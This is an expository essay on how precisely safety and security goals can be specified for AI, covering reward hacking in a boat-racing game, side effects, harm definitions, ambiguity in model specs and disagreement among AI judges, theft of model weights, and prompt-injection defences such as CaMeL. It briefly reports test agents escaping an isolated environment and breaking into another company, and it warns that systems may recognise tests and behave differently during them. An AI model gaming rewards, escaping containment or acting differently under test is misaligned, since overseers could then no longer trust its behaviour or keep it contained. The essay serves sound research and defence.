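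They think regulators should set the values, because the values determine what drivers are entitled to assume about each other. This seems right. A manufacturer may want short gaps, since other drivers cut in front of cars that hang back, while the people in the car ahead have good reason to want long ones. The regulator has to decide how much delay to accept in exchange for fewer collisions, which is the old question of tolerable risk. Different values might also suit wet or icy roads, or robots that respond faster than people.

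The proof also assumes that the car knows where the other cars are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour. The estimate depends on the systems failing independently. Fog that blinds two sensors at once would violate that assumption, as did the difficult inputs on which all three programs failed.

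### When someone is looking for the fault

A failure rate applies to a system in a particular environment. In Butler and Finelli's model, a faulty program gives the wrong answer every time it receives certain inputs, and its failures are random only because those inputs arrive at random. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

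An attacker chooses the inputs, so a route to failure that would be triggered by accident one time in a million "might be 100% exploited", according to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*.

Suppose a cash machine asks for a six-digit code, and a programming mistake makes one of the million possible codes open the safe, which costs the bank £500,000. If customers type codes at random, the average loss is 50 pence per use. A second machine doesn't have the fault, but its extra checks cost the bank £1 per use. The first machine is cheaper when codes are typed at random, but a thief who learns the faulty code will type it every time, and the bank will lose £500,000 each time he does.

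The two ways of choosing a machine correspond to two objectives. Let L(θ, x) be the loss when a system of design θ receives input x, and let P(x) be how often x turns up in normal use. An engineer who cares about the average chooses the design that achieves

min over θ of Σ P(x) L(θ, x)

where the sum covers every possible input. An engineer who expects an attacker chooses the design that achieves

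min over θ of max over x in A of L(θ, x)

where A is the set of inputs that the attacker can supply. The second objective, known as *minimax*, makes the largest possible loss as small as it can be. In the example, the averages are £0.50 and £1, so the first objective selects the faulty machine. The largest losses are £500,000 and £1, so the second selects the sound one. P(x) doesn't appear in the second formula, because the attacker isn't going to pick his inputs at random.

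Qi and colleagues say that reducing accidents is often a problem of the first type, while security is inherently a problem of the second. They add that this makes judgements about security more binary, since researchers tend to lose faith in a defence once a single attack gets past it. The same defence may still be good at preventing accidents, just as a childproof cap helps protect children even though it won't stop a poisoner.

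A safety goal can also consider the worst case. The following-distance rule does, because it covers any braking up to b_f, however rare. It even works against a fraudster who wants to be hit from behind, provided that he brakes no harder than b_f and doesn't reverse. The minimax objective is only as precise as the set A, which an engineer has to take from a threat model. If the thief can also drill into the safe, the formula doesn't account for that unless somebody has included drilling in A.

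### Attempts to measure security

Security has some numbers too, such as the odds of guessing a PIN before the bank locks the card, or an attacker's advantage in the encryption game. These figures remain valid against an intelligent attacker because the defender supplies the randomness. If the bank picked the PIN at random, a thief can't improve his odds by choosing his guesses cleverly.

A figure for a whole system in use is much harder to get. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood and several colleagues tentatively proposed treating a break-in as reliability engineers treat a failure, and measuring the rate of breaches or the chance of completing a task without one. They thought an attacker's effort might be a better measure than time, because a year without attacks is no evidence that a system can resist one. Engineers could then estimate how much effort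 an attacker would need, on average, before the next breach. The paper left open how to measure effort and whether the comparison with reliability would hold.

Sixteen years later, Vilhelm Verendel reviewed the research on quantified security from 1981 to 2008 in *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009). He found that it was still unclear whether most of the methods were valid. Researchers had rarely checked them against data from real systems, and many had borrowed assumptions from fields such as reliability theory without evidence that those assumptions apply to attackers.

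More data would help only up to a point. An insurer can work out a town's burglary rate from past burglaries, and that rate may be useful for setting next year's premiums. But burglars, unlike rust, can learn from one another. If someone posts a video that shows how to open the town's most popular lock with a hairpin, the old rate is no longer a reliable guide. Similarly, a bank can calculate a thief's chance of guessing a PIN in three tries but not his chance of getting the money, since he may stand behind a customer and watch her type it.

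## Why safety goals for AI are hard to state

The rule about following distance can be exact because a car has one purpose, its engineers can list most of what could go wrong, and everyone agrees that a collision is bad. A general-purpose chatbot may help one user with a tax return and another with a child's fever. Nobody can list the hazards of everything users will ask it, and an answer that helps one user may injure another.

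*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many different facts, so a program that checked the rule would need a very detailed model of the world. If the chatbot advises a woman to leave a steady job, the result may depend on next year's economy. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes. Some cases would also be borderline. If the woman ends up poorer but happier, people will disagree about whether the advice harmed her. A more precise definition of harm would settle that disagreement, but checking the rule would still require predicting the economy.

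Some parts of a self-driving car are just as hard to specify. Its vision system has to recognise pedestrians, and a formal definition of a pedestrian would have to cover people on crutches, in wheelchairs and hidden behind umbrellas. The computer scientist Sanjit Seshia, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, recommends specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead. Engineers can require it to keep a minimum distance from every object, and a car that does so is safe even if it mistakes a pedestrian for a postbox. This works because distance is a good proxy for danger on a road, but it is hard to think of a similar measurement for a conversation.

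### Objectives that leave things out

Developers often tell an AI system what to do by means of a reward function, which gives a number to each result. Training then pushes the system towards actions that earn high numbers. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI used this method on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners:

1. The researchers wanted the program to win races.
2. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, so they rewarded points, expecting the boat to collect them on its way to the finish.
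3. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it went round in circles hitting them.
4. The boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

The reward was precise, since the game's software could count the points in any run, but it was inadequate because the researchers wanted something other than points. Points had been a reasonable measure of racing skill as long as the players were people who wanted to win. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the informal principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They conclude that a safety specification may need to be very accurate if the system it applies to is good at planning. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. Once a boiler's pressure is below the limit, lowering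 it further does not satisfy the specification any better, whereas the boat could always get more points.

Another kind of failure is a side effect, which is damage to something the objective leaves out. Suppose a household robot earns 10 points for each box it carries across a room and loses 1 point for each second it takes. The direct route takes 4 seconds but knocks over a vase. Going around takes 6 seconds. The robot earns 6 points for the direct route and 4 for the detour, so it breaks the vase.

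The designer could subtract 50 points for breaking the vase, but the robot might then roll over a sleeping cat. To cover everything, the designer could subtract points for any change in the room apart from the boxes. But then the robot would have a reason to stop the householder from making tea, because she would move the cups. The designer could instead subtract points only for changes that would not have happened if the robot had stood still. The robot would then have no reason to interfere with the tea, but it would also have no reason to catch a vase that a child has knocked off a shelf.

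The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield have compared objectives like these to incomplete contracts. A contract that pays a removal man by the box probably doesn't mention vases either. He still walks around the vase because he knows what customers expect and because a court would hold him to an unwritten duty of care. Law and custom fill the gaps in his contract, but the robot is guided only by its points. On this view, developers therefore need to build systems that can fill gaps in a similar way.

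One proposal of this kind is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell helped to develop. It describes a person and an AI system as two players in a game with the same reward function, which only the person knows. The system has to work out what she wants from what she does and says. But observing people often isn't enough to determine what they want. A robot may notice that the householder always puts plates to the left of bowls, which could be a preference or only a habit. Dalrymple and colleagues report that most sources of data, even in unlimited amounts, are consistent with several reward functions.

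### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to bring the standards of aircraft and nuclear engineering to AI, by requiring a quantitative guarantee for systems that could do serious damage. Each guarantee has three components:

- A *world model* predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action.
- A *safety specification* states in mathematics which effects are acceptable.
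- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

Let π be the system's policy, the rule that picks its actions from what it has observed, and let m be the world model. The specification ψ assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of policy and model. For a household robot, ψ(π, m) might be the probability under m that the robot injures somebody within a year. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system passes if the number is low enough.

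Such a guarantee can be no better than the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for a proof that covers n steps. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the system should behave as proved with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, and the system takes a million steps, the chance that it makes no errors is about 37%.

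The paper also ranks safety specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The intuitions of a group of human judges |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an AI system interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Logic in which trained neural networks supply the meaning of some concepts |
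| 5 | Parts that AI generates and people check |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every situation |

The sample specifications in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues quickly become harder to state precisely. When an AI system translates a program from one language to another, the new program must do the same as the old one and be free of certain classes of security flaw. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the first requirement is easy to define in some cases. For a machine that makes DNA, they would reject any sequence that someone could use to produce a pathogen or another substance harmful to health. Stating this rule mathematically would require a description of what every possible sequence can do in a human body.

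Critics of the proposal focus their objections on this step, because a proof is about symbols and nobody has a model of the human body from which one could prove that a new virus is harmless. A model of misinformation might be even harder to build, because it would have to predict who will share a chatbot's answer and what they will add to it. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone gives it a false caption. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that one such proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

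Even if a proof about a DNA machine were perfect, the buyer would still have to make sure that the machine on her bench is the one the proof describes, with the same wiring and no secret changes.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee will then be weaker where the model is less reliable. Every approach to safety depends on some beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. An AI system could also be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

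The second reply is a good one, because testers who try a chatbot on a thousand questions also assume that the next thousand will be similar. The last reply is insufficient because, although a dangerous system that can predict the world may contain an accurate model of it, people would also have to be able to read and check that model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them, much as the following-distance rule covers any braking up to a limit.

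### Harm compared with what?

A world model that predicted everything would still leave open which results count as harm. One candidate for a general safety specification limits how much an AI system may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing:

Pr(harm | the system acts) − Pr(harm | the system does nothing) ≤ ε

Like the aviation target, this goal includes a number, and it excludes harm that would have happened anyway. But it isn't precise until someone defines harm, and doing nothing is only one of several baselines people might want.

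Imagine an AI system that chooses drugs for patients with a dangerous infection, with ε set at 5 percentage points. Without treatment, 40% of patients die. Drug A cures half of the patients and has no effect on the others, so 20% die. Drug B stops the infection in everyone, but 20% of patients die from a reaction to the drug. With drug C, the usual treatment, only 10% die. The system may choose A or B, and the verdict depends on how the specification counts harm:

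| What the specification counts | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, compared with no treatment | 20 points lower: passes | 20 points lower: passes |
| Deaths, compared with drug C | 10 points higher: fails | 10 points higher: fails |
| Patients the drug kills who would have lived without treatment | None: passes | 12%: fails |

The 12% figure is based on the assumption that the reaction to drug B is equally likely in patients the infection would have killed and in the 60% who would have recovered anyway. All three versions are precise, but they lead to different verdicts on the two drugs.

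In 2022 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proposed a formal definition of harm that resembles the last row of the table. It compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person if the system had taken some default action, such as giving no treatment. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published another account around the same time, which uses a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Halpern is also a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which includes a short definition along the same lines. Its authors give each outcome a utility, which is a number from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. An action harms someone if both of these conditions hold:

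- The outcome has a lower utility than the default.
- The system could have acted differently, and its choice caused this outcome instead of a better one.

Suppose an AI system gives a patient called Ann drug A, and she dies. She would also have died without treatment, but drug C would have saved her. By Richens's definition, the system harmed her if the default action is drug C, but not if the default action is no treatment, because she would have died anyway.

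Under the other definition, whether the system harmed Ann depends on the default utility. Let death have a utility of 0 and recovery 1. In a city hospital where patients with this infection normally recover, the default might be 0.9. Ann's outcome is worse than that, and giving her drug A instead of drug C caused it, so the system harmed her. In a remote clinic where such patients normally die, the default might be 0. Ann's outcome isn't below 0, so the system did not harm her, even if the clinic had drug C in stock. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the default depends on context and forms part of the model. They call their definition a starting point.

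Comparing with inaction also has problems. A chatbot that never answers anyone satisfies the limit, even when someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack. In other cases it isn't clear what doing nothing means. A self-driving car whose controller shuts down on a motorway endangers everyone around it, so Dalrymple and colleagues want such systems to have a backup that can bring them to a safe state.

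The formula also doesn't specify whose harm counts. Drug C might be an antibiotic that doctors hold back so that bacteria don't become resistant to it. A specification that protects each patient would require the system to give it to Ann, while one that protects the whole population might forbid this. One could also describe the situation at the level of cells or entire species, and engineering gives no reason to prefer any one level.

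Some people who work on formal verification would rather keep human values out of the top-level specification, because human beings are hard to describe in code and proofs most often go wrong in complicated specifications. Engineers have dealt with complicated programming languages by verifying the compiler together with the program, so that the final claim about the system no longer mentions the language. Perhaps they could likewise make a model of human beings part of what they verify instead of part of the goal. However, it is difficult to find a goal that protects people without referring to them.

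### Three expectations

Safety for a general-purpose AI system might be *formally specifiable*, meaning that people could state it in mathematics and turn the statement into something a computer can check. It might be only *informally specifiable*. For example, a philosopher might correctly define a safe system as one that does what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think, but nobody could turn that definition into a program. Or safety might be *unspecifiable*, meaning that nobody will ever be able to write down what it is.

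Hardly anyone seems to expect a complete formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues are among the most hopeful, and they expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two candidates differ. But even they allow for using several specifications at once, or estimates, where nobody can define the right behaviour. The goal of "provably beneficial" AI, which their co-author Stuart Russell supports, seems to be informal. A proof might show that a system benefits a person whose preferences it is still learning, even though nobody has written those preferences down.

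Chlipala and Dodds, with their doubts about complete specifications, are closer to the pessimistic end, although neither of them dismisses partial ones.

### Rules in ordinary language

In the meantime, AI companies write rules in English. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long public documents that describe how each company's models should behave. Both are informal specifications, level 2 in the ranking above. Developers use documents like these in training, often by having one AI model judge whether another model's answers comply.

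In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations in which such rules conflict or give no clear answer. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling his board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's computing costs, with no caveats. Helping the user with his task conflicts with giving the company accurate advice.

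Twelve models from four companies then answered the requests. An AI model scored each answer from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured each value. Of about 300,000 distinct requests, more than 220,000 led to significant disagreement between at least two of the models, and more than 70,000 led to disagreement among most of them.

OpenAI's five models provide better evidence that a rulebook is vague than disagreement between companies does, because all five are supposed to follow the Model Spec, while each company trains its models differently. Three AI judges received the whole Model Spec and decided by majority whether each answer complied. All five models broke the rules on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where they strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues infer that the rules are often at fault, because at least one of five very different answers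 should usually be acceptable if the rules are consistent.

Their examples support this. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid giving dangerous information. If a researcher asks about something risky that the document doesn't list, a model breaks one rule by answering and the other by refusing. In another example, all five models declined to give instructions for making a gun at home, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges found that all the answers complied, so the rules did not distinguish a helpful refusal from an unhelpful one.

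The percentages don't measure how often rules conflict in ordinary use, since the researchers designed every request to create a conflict. The models may also simply be bad at some of the requests.

#### How often judges agree

The three judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1%, OpenAI's o3 in 35.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of the answers, but Claude and o3 would have agreed on about half if each had flagged its share of answers at random. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

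Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements between the AI judges came from different readings of the Model Spec's rules, not from carelessness. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. o3 rated the response as compliant because nothing in the course was false. Claude rated it as a violation on the grounds that leaving out established science breaks the rule about factual accuracy. The Model Spec doesn't settle which reading is right, and people could disagree about it in the same way.

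The number of rules may also affect the verdict. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six AI judges a simplified version of the Model Spec with 57 rules and no order of priority. The judges considered 500 conversations in two ways. They judged each conversation against the whole set of rules, and then against one rule at a time. Let a verdict be 1 for a violation, ½ for "unsure" and 0 for no violation. Since breaking any rule breaks the set, a consistent judge should satisfy

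verdict on the whole set = the highest verdict on any single rule

With only two rules, judges violated this equation in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations. With all 57, they violated it in 40% to 80%, nearly always because they were more lenient when they were given the rules together. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this answer broke the rule against giving regulated advice. When it was given all 57 rules, it found no violations.

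Repeated checks alone would produce part of the increase. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of its single-rule checks, and the errors are independent, 57 checks will produce at least one false report in 68% of conversations. A strict judge could also find that almost any dull answer breaks rules such as "be creative" and "be warm", so the verdict on the whole set may sometimes be more sensible. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the Model Spec has no agreed right answers to compare the verdicts with. Their result still matters for training, because developers who check one rule at a time may be enforcing a different standard than if they checked the whole document.

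Clearer rules made one judge more consistent. An automatic process revised the rules, and two of the resulting versions stated which rules take priority and added exceptions. With these two versions, the judge went from inconsistent to consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of all conversations, and from consistent to inconsistent on only 4%. Training a judge to be consistent reduced its inconsistency rate from 71% to 38%.

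Judges seem to agree more when the question is narrower. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI, pairs of people judged whether a model's answer was a case of one named violation. They agreed 88.9% of the time, and an AI judge agreed with them almost as often. *TenetBench* (2026), which uses professional codes of ethics in Russian, had three people judge whether a norm had been broken, and all three agreed on 75% of items. The figures from Zhang and colleagues imply that their three AI judges all agreed on only about 58% of answers. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues chose hard cases and used models instead of people.

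Courts have dealt with ambiguous rules for centuries. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that legal systems have ways to write clearer rules and to limit judges' discretion in applying them, while current AI training methods have neither. In its experiments, repeatedly revising the rules and giving instructions modelled on legal principles of interpretation both showed some promise. But courts also have the authority to settle a disputed question. If two AI judges disagree about the science course, someone at the company still has to decide which is right.

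### Narrow goals

Not every safety goal for AI is like this. A hospital could require that its AI system never prescribe an adult more than 4 grams of paracetamol in any 24 hours. If d(t) is the dose at time t, the rule is that for every time T,

the sum of d(t) from T to T + 24 hours ≤ 4 grams

Any program with access to the prescriptions can check this rule, which is a formal safety property because no later prescription can undo an overdose. The rule isn't fully adequate, since a small or sick patient may need a lower limit, and prescription records won't show a cold remedy that the patient bought over the counter. Still, it prevents a well-known kind of poisoning, and writing it didn't require a general definition of harm.

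A shutdown test can be equally exact. Testers might send a stop command at 1,000 random moments and require the system to halt within one second each time, and they would all agree on whether it passed. But passing the test would not show that the system would also stop outside the laboratory. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system could recognise a test by features that occur only in tests and behave differently during it.

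One proposal is to start with narrow goals, such as AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and DNA machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. A ban on certain pathogens is much easier to specify than a ban on everything harmful, because engineers can check an order against a list. But the machine would still make any dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to list.

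## How precise security goals are for AI models and agents

Security goals for AI range from preventing the theft of a model's weights to keeping a chatbot from saying anything harmful. It is clearest what counts as a violation, and who could detect one, when the goal is to prevent weight theft. Both are less clear when a goal depends on what a piece of text means.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. The goal "no unauthorised copy of the weights leaves our computers" is about as exact as a goal for AI gets. An investigator who finds a suspicious file on someone else's machine can compare it with the original, number by number.

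The goal of protecting a model's weights is less exact when it includes mimicry. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, covers mimicry as well as theft and copying. One form of mimicry is distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an old one. The new weights may not match the original weights anywhere, so someone has to decide how closely one model may resemble another before it counts as stolen.

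A theft can also be hard to detect, because the owner still has the original. According to RAND, most operations by the most capable groups go on for years before anyone discovers them.

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system should stop:

| Level | Attackers | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Likely stop them |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Likely stop most attempts |
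| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Likely stop them |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers, on standard operations | Likely stop most operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on top-priority operations | Plausibly stop most operations |

These definitions state who the attacker is, which many security goals leave out, but nobody can test a system against them directly. A company can't hire a hostile intelligence service to attack its system with full effort. Even if it could, one failed attempt wouldn't show that most attempts would fail.

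Each level therefore has a benchmark, a list of protective measures. SL1 includes multi-factor authentication, which an auditor can easily check. SL5 includes eight independent layers of security, which is harder to check because two layers may share a weakness that nobody has noticed. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

The link between a benchmark and its level rests on the judgement of the 32 experts RAND interviewed. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An auditor could therefore tell a company precisely whether it meets the benchmark, but experts would still disagree about whom its defences would stop.

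RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft, sets out requirements that companies would have to start on years ahead. It assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

One of the requirements is unusually exact. The company keeps the weights in an isolated part of its network, and hardware on the boundary limits how much data can leave per second, whoever sends it. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 20 kilobytes per second. Sending out the whole file would take

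2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (2 × 10⁴ bytes per second) = 10⁸ seconds

or a little over three years. This holds even for a thief who controls every computer inside the boundary, provided that he can't tamper with the limiter or shrink the file. Meanwhile, 20 kilobytes per second is enough for about 3,000 words of English, so the company's own researchers can still use the model.

Thiergart and colleagues point out that the calculation works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. A company that served millions of customers from inside the boundary would need a far higher limit. The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them very useful and compatible with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to that work.

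A limit of this kind also doesn't protect short secrets. Someone could send out a research idea that fits into a 20-kilobyte memo in one second. In a later report, RAND finds that the techniques and know-how behind AI progress are much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread over code, documents, messages and what people know. An engineer who changes jobs takes some of this know-how with her, and it would be hard to say exactly when that becomes theft.

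### Isolating a network

Thiergart and colleagues also require an air gap, meaning that the network where a company develops its model has no connection to any outside network. An inspector can check this by following the cables and looking for wireless parts. Developers who test an AI system's hacking skills often want a similar boundary that lets the system reach only practice targets. Violations of this boundary are also easy to recognise. When OpenAI's test agents got out of an isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the boundary was clear, but OpenAI had failed to enforce it.

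"No connection" is narrower than the owner's goal that no secret gets out. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking a company to steal weights, including reaching air-gapped networks and picking up signals from equipment. The draft standard therefore adds shielding against such signals and bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the rooms concerned.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that an attacker might get data out by combining several approved operations, even though only approved software may run on the chips that handle the weights. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. A rule that approves operations one at a time can allow such a combination, much as Bell and LaPadula's rules about files allowed the clerk to signal to the cook by filling a disk.

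### What an agent may do

An assistant that manages somebody's email has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so it can't work behind an air gap. Its owner needs a rule about what the assistant may do with which data. The rule has to hold even under prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presented CaMeL, a system that doesn't rely on a model to recognise prompt injections. Suppose a user asks her assistant to send the minutes from Monday's meeting to everyone who attended.

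1. One language model sees only her request. It writes a short program that finds the minutes, gets the attendees' addresses and sends them the file.
2. A second model reads the minutes and picks out the addresses. It has no access to tools, so nothing in the minutes can make it send or delete anything.
3. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It attaches labels to each value that record where the value came from and who may read it.
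4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy.

The plan stays the same whatever the minutes contain, which is noninterference applied to instructions instead of secrets. But the contents of the minutes can still do damage. If an outsider has managed to add his address to the list of attendees, the plan will send him the file. To prevent this, the policy might allow the assistant to send a file only to people who already have permission to read it:

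recipients ⊆ readers(file)

The outsider isn't one of the permitted readers, so the interpreter blocks the message or prompts the user for a decision. Any program can check the rule by comparing two lists, without using a model to classify the outsider's address as suspicious.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel booking. The first version of their paper reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with its guarantee in place. A later version reports 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. CaMeL therefore completes about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the undefended agent, a reduction that many companies would probably accept.

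The guarantee extends only to what the policy covers. If a stranger's email gives the wrong date for a conference, the assistant's summary may repeat it, and no rule about recipients forbids that. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL doesn't stop attacks that only change the content of a summary.

They also acknowledge that someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The maker of the email software could supply a general rule, but the one above would stop a lawyer from sending a contract to a new client, because the client has never had permission to read it. Her firm could make an exception for clients, but it would then need an accurate list of them. The lawyer could instead approve each message herself, although people who get such requests all day tend to click "yes" without reading.

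An office that already controls who can open each document has made most of these decisions, and CaMeL can enforce them, but a family that wants help with its email hasn't made them and may not want to. Bell and LaPadula's model could protect the war plan only after an official had labeled it, and someone has to do the same for the data an agent handles.

### Telling an instruction from data

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. An ordinary chatbot receives instructions and data together, so the model has to tell them apart. To prevent prompt injection in such a chatbot, a developer needs to define what separates an instruction from data.

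Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, found no established definition of this separation and proposed one. In their opening example, a user asks an email assistant to summarise her messages. In one of them, Daniel, who is planning a team event, asks for a reply confirming that she got his email. The assistant sends the reply, although she only asked for a summary.

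Daniel made a normal request to a colleague, with no intent to attack anyone, and the assistant treated it as an order to itself. It would have made the same mistake if a thief had written the message. People who distinguish safety from security by intent would have to call the mistake a safety problem in Daniel's case and a security problem in the thief's. Lin and colleagues, who use intent, count prompt injection as a security problem, although they use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include attacks that get a chatbot past its safety filters.

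The definition by Zverev and colleagues avoids the question of intent. It treats a model as having two slots, one for instructions and one for data. Let s be a task, d some data, and x a short extra request called the probe. Let g(a, b) be the probabilities of the model's possible answers when a is in the instruction slot and b is in the data slot. The separation score is the average, over many examples, of

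the difference between g(s, x + d) and g(s + x, d)

The first expression has the probe in the data, and the second has it in the instructions. A model that didn't distinguish between data and instructions would behave the same way in both cases and score zero. A model that carried out the probe only when it was in the instructions would get a high score.

Zverev and colleagues estimated the score using probes with telltale answers. In one example, the task is to classify a text about a product launch as positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. Suppose a model gives the telltale word for 800 of 1,000 probes when they are in the instruction slot, and for 600 of those 800 when they are in the data slot. It has kept instructions and data apart in the other 200 cases, so its score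 is 200 ÷ 800 = 25%.

On 9,160 examples, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13% and 73%. A prompt that told the model not to follow instructions in the data raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, but GPT-4 had helped generate the examples, which may have given it an advantage. For the seven models that the researchers could retrain, further training raised the average score from 38% to 96%, but the models then answered only 50% of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 68%.

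These models are old now, and researchers have since tried to build the separation into the model itself. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates this direction for everything in the data slot, so the same word reaches the rest of the model in a different form when it is in that slot. Models built this way got better separation scores even without training aimed at safety.

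Zverev and colleagues compare the problem to one that computer engineers solved decades ago by letting processors mark parts of memory as not executable. A processor does not run anything in the marked memory, but a model that can recognise data may still follow instructions contained in that data.

The separation score is exact once somebody has chosen the examples and a way to measure the difference between answers, because it identifies an instruction by its position rather than its meaning. It doesn't determine which text belongs in which position. If a user tells her assistant to do whatever Daniel asks, his email should count as instructions, at least up to a point. A request for her bank details presumably goes past that point, but the definition doesn't specify where the limit is. The definition also doesn't set a passing mark, and a model that scores 95% still follows one in twenty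 of the probes it should have ignored.

### Changes too small to see

Researchers who work on image recognition have a much more exact security goal. It comes from the discovery that a program which labels a photograph correctly may label it wrongly after tiny changes to the pixels. Most research on defences uses roughly the same rules. The attacker gets a photograph x with the correct label y, and may add a change δ whose size is at most ε. He succeeds against the program f if

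‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y

One common limit on image attacks allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Anyone can check whether an attack stays within the limit and whether it changed the model's label. Researchers also know the right label for the altered image without looking at it, because a photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat after such a small change.

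In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes to an input that nobody could notice, and didn't find a convincing one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but his viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. A spammer makes his image advertisement from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble any original.

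The most popular example in the research was a stop sign subtly altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking the sign over would be much easier and would require no knowledge of AI. Manufacturers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over.

The limit is also a poor measure of what people can see. Suppose a picture consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, so that a row of pixels has the values 0, 255, 0, 255. If the picture shifts one pixel to the left, the row becomes 255, 0, 255, 0. Every pixel has changed by the largest possible amount, but hardly anyone would notice.

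Gilmer and colleagues describe alternative rules that let the attacker change a picture in any way that preserves its content. A picture of a particular person, for example, must still clearly show that person. This fits an attacker who harasses a woman by posting private photographs of her and wants to get them past a website's filters. The rules are less precise, because somebody has to judge whether the woman is still recognisable.

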